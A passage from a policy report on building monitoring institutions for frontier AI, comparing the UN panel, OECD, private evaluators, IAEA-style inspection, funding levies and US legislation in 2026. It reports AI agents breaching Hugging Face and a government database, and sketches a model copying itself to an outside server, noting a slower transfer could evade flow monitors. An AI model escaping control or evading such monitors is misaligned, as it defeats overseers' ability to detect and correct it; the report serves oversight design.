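In other ways, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is freer than most international bodies. The panel says the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. The AI panel can also work fairly fast. Its first brief, on the Hugging Face breach, came out 62 days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, but the panel's experts had to rely on evidence that others had gathered.

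The panel's subject is also broad. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains, from the economy and agriculture to culture and child safety. The panel warned in the same report that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel can't shorten that delay because it waits for published research, but an institution could do so by measuring the danger directly.

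The independence of the UN's AI panel has been challenged. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN's rules require members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but disclosure does not remove them. Excluding everyone with such ties would rule out many AI risk researchers, because the same donors have funded much of the research in the field.

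The OECD also summarises information from others. Its incident monitor counts news reports, and since 2025 it has published companies' voluntary answers to a questionnaire about how they manage risks. Both help compare countries and companies, but neither involves testing a model. China and India are not OECD members.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science comes closest to international measurement. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten founding members that did not include China. Christoph lists the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea among its members, which are developing shared evaluation methods and documentation standards. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. Anyone could download the model, so the institutes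 avoided the hardest problem, which is getting access. The network has no laboratory of its own, so what it can measure depends on its members' staff and access.

### Private evaluators

METR has published more about what happens inside frontier AI companies than any government has. Most of its funding comes from philanthropy. In 2024 the Audacious Project, which pools large donations, provided $17 million for METR's share of a joint programme with the research organisation RAND. METR does not charge companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free access to their models and free computing credits.

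METR has been willing to contradict both OpenAI and Anthropic, so its judgements seem independent. But companies decide how much evidence it can see and how much it can publish, as both did in 2026.

Epoch AI needs less cooperation because it works largely from satellite images, company accounts and released models. Its main funder has been Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose principal donors are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Epoch AI also accepts commissions, and one from OpenAI damaged its reputation. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematical problems, and could see most of the questions and answers. Epoch AI did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. It later acknowledged it should have been more open, especially with the mathematicians who wrote the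 problems.

Private groups can hire quickly and publish without a minister's approval. But their donors can leave, as happened at ProMED, and nobody would have a duty to replace METR if it closed. Governments could make such groups more secure by accrediting them as auditors and guaranteeing their access by law. The annual audits that Illinois will require could be a start.

| | Tests models? | Access to unreleased models | Resources | Reach |
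|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Yes | Voluntary | $10 million a year | United States |
| AI Security Institute | Yes | Voluntary | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | Britain, with help for other governments |
| EU AI Office | It can | Legal power, of disputed extent | 36 staff in its evaluation unit | Companies that sell models in the EU |
| UN panel | No | None | 40 experts, existing UN resources and gifts | Worldwide |
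| OECD | No | None | Money from member governments | Mostly rich countries |
| Network of institutes | Through its members | Through its members | Its members' staff | Mostly allies of the United States |
| METR | Yes | By negotiation | Donations | Companies that agree |
| Epoch AI | Yes | Rare | Donations and commissions | Anything visible from outside |

### Four proposals for something new

The most modest proposal is a body that collects and shares information. *The Case for a Global AI Observatory* (2023), by Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and colleagues, proposes that it keep a standard database of incidents and a register of the most important AI systems, collect figures on spending and uses, convene working groups on AI's effects, and publish an annual report. Governments could accept this easily because the observatory would not inspect anyone, but without inspections it would have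 little information about unreleased models. The OECD and the UN panel also already do parts of this work.

An observatory inside the United Nations could have more authority. In 2023 a UN advisory body on AI said that international governance might need to include monitoring risks, reporting incidents and coordinating emergency responses. In its final report in 2024, the body recommended the scientific panel instead, but added that governments might have to consider an institution with monitoring and verification powers if the risks became more serious. To turn the panel into an observatory, governments would have to give it permanent analysts and send it incident reports by fixed deadlines, much as they notify WHO of outbreaks.

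OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the most ambitious proposal in May 2023, writing that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. Above a certain level of capability or computing power, an international authority would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. In theory, this authority would meet nearly all the criteria, but governments would have to give up more control than under any other proposal.

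A scientific expert group would start by working out monitoring methods, and its members would not have to decide which models to ban. The precedents are the groups of 1958 and 1976 that worked out how to detect nuclear tests. In Venice in September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for independent research on ways to verify developers' safety claims. An expert group could try out devices that measure how a data centre uses its chips. It could also check whether laboratories in different countries get the same results when they test the same model.

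The nuclear precedents also suggest two risks. Negotiators may treat a provisional estimate as a bargaining position, as they did after 1958, so an AI group would do better to publish ranges and revise them regularly. An AI group may also have less time to prepare than the 1976 group, which had 18 years before talks on a full test ban began. Seismic waves behaved the same way for all of that time, but a hard AI test can become obsolete within months, so the AI group would need a working monitoring system to practise on as well as annual meetings.

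### Can inspectors treat AI like uranium?

The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks whether governments are diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors rely heavily on bookkeeping:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 60 kg. It should have 480 kg left. If inspectors measure 471 kg, 9 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, so the inspectors would investigate, although a measurement error of 2 per cent could explain the gap.

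Criticisms of the analogy with AI include Ian Stewart's *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* and Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, both published in 2023. One basic difficulty is that AI models are files, so a thief can copy one and leave the original in place, and an inventory check would find nothing missing. Another is that the 8 kg threshold is based on physics and has lasted for decades, while better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed to produce a dangerous model.

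AI also differs from nuclear material in who owns it. Governments own or tightly control most material that could go into a bomb, while private companies own frontier models, sell access to millions of customers and treat the details as trade secrets. An inspector who learned how a company trained its model would leave with valuable information, which is less true of an inspector who weighs plutonium.

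Another objection is that nuclear inspections took a long time to become effective. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima. Iraq hid a weapons programme from IAEA inspectors until after the Gulf War of 1991, partly because the inspectors focused on the sites Iraq had declared. Governments agreed on a stronger model for inspections only in 1997, forty years after the agency's founding.

These objections are much weaker for chips. A chip can't be in two places, few companies make advanced ones, and the bookkeeping formula works. If a data centre had 100,000 chips, received 20,000, shipped 5,000 and now has 112,000, then 3,000 are missing. An agency modelled on the IAEA could therefore track hardware reasonably well, but it would need other methods to judge what a model can do or whether it obeys its operators.

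An international institution could certify countries instead of inspecting companies, as Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. The UN's aviation agency audits national safety authorities in a similar way. National regulators would oversee the companies, and members would restrict trade in AI products and chips with countries that failed certification. This would keep most trade secrets within each country, but it would work only if each regulator had enough staff, which CAISI would struggle to afford on its current budget.

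### One warning, three designs

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model. One night, a terabyte of data is sent to a rented server in Japan, and part of the model's log is missing. The data may be a badly configured backup, or it may be a copy of the model, which could then run outside the company's control. At one gigabit a second, the transfer takes about 2.2 hours, so it finishes before anyone arrives for work.

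Under a **single agency**, the company would have to report the transfer to a duty officer. Inspectors would visit the company and the Japanese data centre, compare the two files and check whether other developers had reported anything similar. The great advantage of this design is that one team would see both ends of the transfer. But the American government would have to give foreign inspectors access to an unreleased model. If the agency's leaders hesitated to announce bad news, as WHO's did over Ebola in 2014, nobody else would have the evidence to contradict them.

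With **national centres sharing data**, the company would tell CAISSI, whose security-cleared staff could arrive the same day. CAISSI would alert its Japanese counterpart, which would ask the server's owner to preserve the file. Each step depends on somebody choosing to pass the warning on. If each of the three handovers had an 80 per cent chance of happening in time, the chance of the warning reaching the server's owner in time would be 51 per cent. If a legal duty raised the chance to 95 per cent for the company and for CAISSI, the overall chance would be 72 per cent.

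The company's own handover might well be the weakest, as OpenAI's delay over the Medicare breach suggests. In Japan, the server's owner would see only that a customer had a large file.

Under a **treaty body** like the CTBTO, devices at declared data centres would record unusually large data flows and alert every member within hours, without waiting for a report. Japanese, British and Chinese analysts could all examine the alert, so no single government could suppress it. But the devices would measure the amount of data and not its content, so ordinary backups would set off many false alarms. A model that sent the file at a hundredth of the speed would take nine days and might go undetected.

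Inspectors would still have to visit to find out what the file contained. If the members had to approve the inspection first, as under the test-ban treaty, somebody could erase the server while they debated. The design also needs a treaty, which the countries with the most to hide would have to accept.

Governments could combine the designs. The influenza network already divides its work between national laboratories and a few international centres. For AI, national centres could investigate and have a duty to forward certain kinds of warning within a day. Meanwhile, an expert group could develop the devices that a treaty body might later use. This arrangement seems the most practical because it can start with existing staff and does not need every country's agreement. The duty to forward warnings would matter most in the United States, where the companies are and where CAISSI has stopped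 publishing even its routine results.

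## Who would pay for AI monitoring, and who would block it?

A lasting duty on American companies to forward warnings would need an act of Congress, because a president can easily withdraw an executive order. On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring AI developers to report safety incidents. One Republican's objection stopped it. The same day, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety.

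### Did the 2026 incidents change anything?

By then AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government database. These incidents fit Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event fairly well, since they were sudden and showed that worse could happen. They also came when AI was getting intense attention. At the UN General Assembly's debate that September, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

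The incidents can't explain all of this. ChatGPT came out two months after the 2022 debate, so the number of speeches would have risen anyway. American proposals for federal testing also predate the breaches. Republican Senator Josh Hawley's bill for mandatory tests went to committee on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before Warner's request. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no later action.

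The incidents prompted many proposals. In mid-September senators were negotiating a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Other senators wanted the Federal Trade Commission to enforce disclosure rules (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to advance an AI Emergency Button Act, but the Senate blocked that too (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Signatories ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies cited the summer's incidents in a letter demanding mandatory independent audits, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

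None of these proposals had become law by early December. Signé's distinction between reaching the agenda and adopting a policy fits the American case well. Britain did promise its AI Security Institute £120 million in new money in October.

The November elections may matter more than the incidents. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of concern about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that Uuk cites from the *Financial Times*. But voters who oppose data centres because of electricity bills may not care much about incident reports.

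### Promises, mandates and money

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and behaviour, including whether it hacks systems it was not meant to touch.
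2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

This is a sensible way to run a company, and the outside auditor is a real addition. But it leaves a large gap in public monitoring, because the reports go only to the company's own board. The accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it "morally binding" and the text leaves open turning the steps into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

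Warner's bill would have gone much further. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

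The reporting rule might have helped in the Hugging Face breach. An OpenAI team noticed around 26 May that agents had reached the internet without permission. If that had counted as an incident, the company would have had to report it by about 25 June, 16 days before the attack began. The rule on early access would have helped less, since OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the agents.

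Warner asked for unanimous consent on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which did not yet have a bill number (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Such a request fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. The result shows that one powerful senator was opposed, but not how a majority would have voted.

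Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal law to deal with the growing patchwork of state rules. His own talks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were stalled that day, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Cruz will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse then, so Warner would have to reintroduce his. He would normally need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

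António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, is in an even weaker position. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

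Guterres can't make governments negotiate, and his term ends in December, eleven months before his deadline. The UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives diplomats somewhere to meet, but its first session, in July, was not meant to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online.

| 2026 | What it is | Who has to comply? | New public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September | Promise by six companies | Nobody, legally | None |
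| Warner's bill, September | Proposed law | Developers, if it passed | Would depend on Congress |
| White House reporting demand, October | Demand with no stated penalty | AI companies | None known |
| British funding, October | Spending decision | Nobody | £120 million |
| Guterres's call, November | Appeal to governments | Nobody | None |

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

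Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no written statement from the talks that included this. An earlier, narrower promise was better documented. Both governments' published accounts of a November 2024 meeting between Xi and President Biden recorded that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

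An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's computers, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect the American government, and a quick call could correct them. But an American official can pass on only what the AI company has reported, and OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

Neither government appears to have explained which incidents the channel covers, who answers it, or whether anyone has used it. Announcing a channel is weak evidence that it works. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between defence ministers and China declined. The Washington–Moscow hotline, which opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, has a better routine, with operators sending test messages every hour.

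### Why a developer might want monitoring

If a developer fears its rivals, it may gain from having someone monitor them. Suppose two companies each decide whether to spend an extra month testing a model. The numbers are one company's gains and losses, in arbitrary units.

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 10 | −20 |
| Company rushes | 5 | 0 |

If the company thinks there is a chance *c* that its rival will test, testing is the better choice when

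10c − 20 × (1 − c) > 5c

A company will test its AI only if its confidence that its rival will also test, *c*, is above 80 per cent. Both companies are best off if both test, yet a company that is only 70 per cent sure its rival will test will rush instead. A trusted monitor could raise *c* above the threshold without punishing anybody.

Now suppose that rushing ahead of a cautious rival is worth 15 instead of 5. The company then rushes even if it is certain the rival will test, so monitoring has to come with a penalty. One of the main uncertainties about voluntary schemes is which case describes the AI industry. Anthropic's refusal to commit alone to the steps it recommends for the whole industry, and OpenAI's proposal for shared limits, suggest that both want assurance that their rivals will show the same restraint, although a company gives up nothing by endorsing shared limits while nobody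 can enforce them.

Delay is the most obvious reason for developers to resist monitoring. Claude Fable 5.2's lead in November equaled about 130 days of progress at the usual pace, so a 45-day wait before release would use up about a third of it. A leading company would lose much less if every rival faced the same wait, which gives it a reason to prefer a law to a voluntary promise, though foreign developers might still escape the law.

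Companies also worry about exposing their secrets. Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice broadly supported a bill that would give CAISSI a statutory basis, but he objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and said data-sharing could expose trade secrets and private records (ArcaMax). Companies have the added worry of liability, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows.

Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies approaching the largest share offerings in history would police themselves if doing so lowered their valuations. Basu reports that Sam Altman promised to delay OpenAI's offering until the company could make "confident safety decisions". Share offerings can also force companies to disclose information. Anthropic first revealed in its prospectus that it had crossed its threshold for accelerated research.

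### When cooperation looks like a cartel

American antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to agree on how fast to develop AI. Courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its motive. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

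Altman is probably right about much of the work. Sharing a security flaw or a test method does not limit anyone's output, and courts judge such arrangements by their effects. An agreed pause is much riskier. Trump's signature on the accord, under which the companies will meet regularly to set standards, may not protect them. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had informally approved it.

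Congress could write an antitrust exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption for AI but welcomed guidance from regulators. A monitoring law would avoid much of the antitrust problem that private agreements raise, because a company that obeys a statute has not made a deal with its rivals.

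### Chip makers, governments and the public

Nvidia sells chips to many competing developers, so it profits from a race whoever wins. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) says the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, while executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown. A register of chips would add paperwork and might put off foreign buyers. In 2025 a Chinese regulator questioned Nvidia about suspected "backdoors" in its chips, and within days the company publicly rejected backdoors and remote kill switches. Nvidia might still accept some tracking in return for permission to export more.

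The United States has more to give up than any other government, because most leading AI developers are American. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The European Union wants a global pact and hopes that a weakened Trump will be easier to persuade. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, sees a chance to work with Congress, though she expects it to take time.

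Poorer countries also want access to computing power. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic amount. Governments without their own AI companies might support monitoring more readily if it came with access to the technology, an exchange similar to the bargain over influenza viruses.

The public would gain most from a warning, but its interest is spread over millions of people, while companies that face audits have lawyers and lobbyists who follow the legislation in detail.

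### Four ways to pay

| Method | Existing example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | NASA's asteroid programme | Elected politicians answer for it | One budget can end it |
| Assessed contributions | CTBTO | Many governments share the cost | A large member may not pay |
| Fees | American drug regulation | Income grows with the workload | The regulator depends on those it reviews |
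| Levy | International oil spill funds | The industry that creates the risk pays | It needs a tax law or a treaty |

An annual appropriation is the quickest funding to arrange, and it provides CAISSI's $10 million. Assessed contributions suit an international body, but relying on one large member is dangerous, as the United States' unpaid dues to the CTBTO show.

Fees give a regulator steady income, but those who pay them sometimes get conditions in return. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) drug reviews, and in exchange the agency accepted deadlines for completing them. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their analysis. If AI developers paid for each test, they might also press for faster tests.

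A levy separates the payment from any particular test. The international oil spill funds collect money from companies according to how much oil they receive by sea, and use it to compensate victims of tanker spills. For AI, the base could be capital spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). An illustrative levy of 0.02 per cent would raise:

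0.0002 × $740 billion = $148 million

Amazon would pay $44 million, Alphabet $41 million, Microsoft $34 million and Meta $29 million. The total is slightly more than the CTBTO's yearly budget and almost 15 times CAISI's. Each company would pay $1 for every $5,000 it spent, so cost is not a serious objection at this scale.

A better objection is to the choice of base, because Amazon's spending includes warehouses, while OpenAI and Anthropic would contribute only indirectly, by renting computers from the companies that pay. Revenue would also swing with investment. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, which would have yielded $82 million at the same rate. Governments could avoid these swings by fixing the budget first and adjusting the rate to meet it. Raising $148 million would have required a rate of 0.036 per cent in 2025, and would require 0.074 per cent if a crash cut spending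 to $200 billion.

A levy of $10 on each H100-equivalent chip would have raised $150 million in total from the 15 million sold by January 2026. Another advantage is that officials would need to know who bought the chips to collect the levy, so the tax records could become the start of a register. That would give anyone opposed to a register a reason to fight the levy.

Levies depend on political support. The American tax on oil that finances spill clean-ups has lapsed several times when Congress failed to renew it. A global levy is even harder to establish. In October 2025, governments postponed a vote on charging ships for their carbon emissions after strong American pressure. An American levy for an American institution therefore looks more realistic than a worldwide one, though raising CAISSI's ordinary budget would be simpler than either.

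### How strong should monitoring be?

People who want to halt the most dangerous AI development need monitoring that can detect cheating. Scher and Thiergart's work on verification suggests that this means tracing chips and entering data centres. The case for such monitoring depends on believing both that a catastrophe could come without a useful warning and that a halt could remain effective while training methods kept improving. Someone who doubts either claim will see little reason to accept inspections this intrusive.

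Some proposals are less demanding. In an open letter to European leaders, which Uuk summarises, the signatories ask the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare about their computing and test results. They also support a Technology Stability Board, which Canada has proposed. Checking declarations would make it riskier for known companies to file false reports, but it would not stop a secret project.

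In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they expect its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They prioritise institutional reform and resilience, which they call the most neglected defence.

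The formula for the value of monitoring helps compare these priorities. In the original example, the system had a 90 per cent chance of detecting the catastrophe, so better responses were worth far more than better detection. Detection may be much less reliable for AI. If the chance of timely detection is only 10 per cent, the benefit falls from $450 million to $50 million a year. Raising that chance to 50 per cent would increase the benefit to $250 million, while a perfect response with detection still at 10 per cent would increase it only to $100 million.

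The example favours monitoring first, but it leaves out an important advantage of resilience. Well-secured hospital computers limit the damage even from an attack that nobody saw coming. Kapoor and colleagues' case for resilience is strongest when many people could cause the danger, as with cyberattacks using open-weight models. It is weaker when the danger is inside one company, because outsiders may not know what to prepare for.

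Other critics worry about the monitor itself. Warner's earlier bill, introduced in July, would have had developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) their models' weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The NSA has expert staff and secure buildings, but it also spies on foreign networks, and an early copy of a model that excels at hacking would help it do so. Its secrets have leaked before. In 2017 hackers published an attack tool that the agency had reportedly developed, and criminals used it in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals.

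The text from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) also defines a frontier model broadly, as one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. This avoids a computing threshold that would soon go out of date, but it gives officials a lot of discretion. Inspectors who read agents' transcripts could also see customers' private conversations. These are good reasons to limit what a monitor may copy and keep, but weaker reasons to have no monitor, because the companies already hold the same models and conversations.

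A regulator can also become too close to the industry. The minimum fine in Warner's July bill was $100,000 a day, while Alphabet plans to invest up to about $560 million a day. A company with that much money can hire away a regulator's best staff and outlast the agency in court. Public funding would reduce this danger but not remove it.

### Is the chance to act shrinking?

In July Guterres told the Global Dialogue that the door to governing AI was still open but "will not stay open long" (L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance*). One political argument for this is that as AI companies grow, they can spend more on lobbying, more savers own their shares, and governments come to depend on their products. On the day of the accord, Trump also launched America.gov, an AI-powered portal to federal services.

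Governments, however, have gained several new powers while AI advanced, which we would not expect if political power were simply draining away. California's reporting law and the EU's enforcement powers both took effect in 2026, and New York's and Illinois's rules follow in 2027. Public concern has grown along with the companies. Oil and tobacco firms were also rich and well connected when governments imposed strict rules on them.

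The argument about speed is stronger. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. At the rate METR measured up to early 2025, the length of task that AI could complete would double nine times over such a period, an increase of about 500-fold. Legislators did adapt by adding general-purpose models to the draft, but enforcement powers that take effect five years after a law is proposed may no longer fit the danger.

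Delay also makes some kinds of monitoring harder. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so a hardware register that started two years late would have nearly eleven times as much capacity to trace. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Models' written reasoning is already becoming less informative.

Waiting has some value, because people who write rules early can choose the wrong measure, as the experts of 1958 did. This is a better reason to postpone a detailed treaty or a fixed limit on capability than to postpone collecting data, since inspectors can change a threshold later but can't recover transcripts that a company has deleted.
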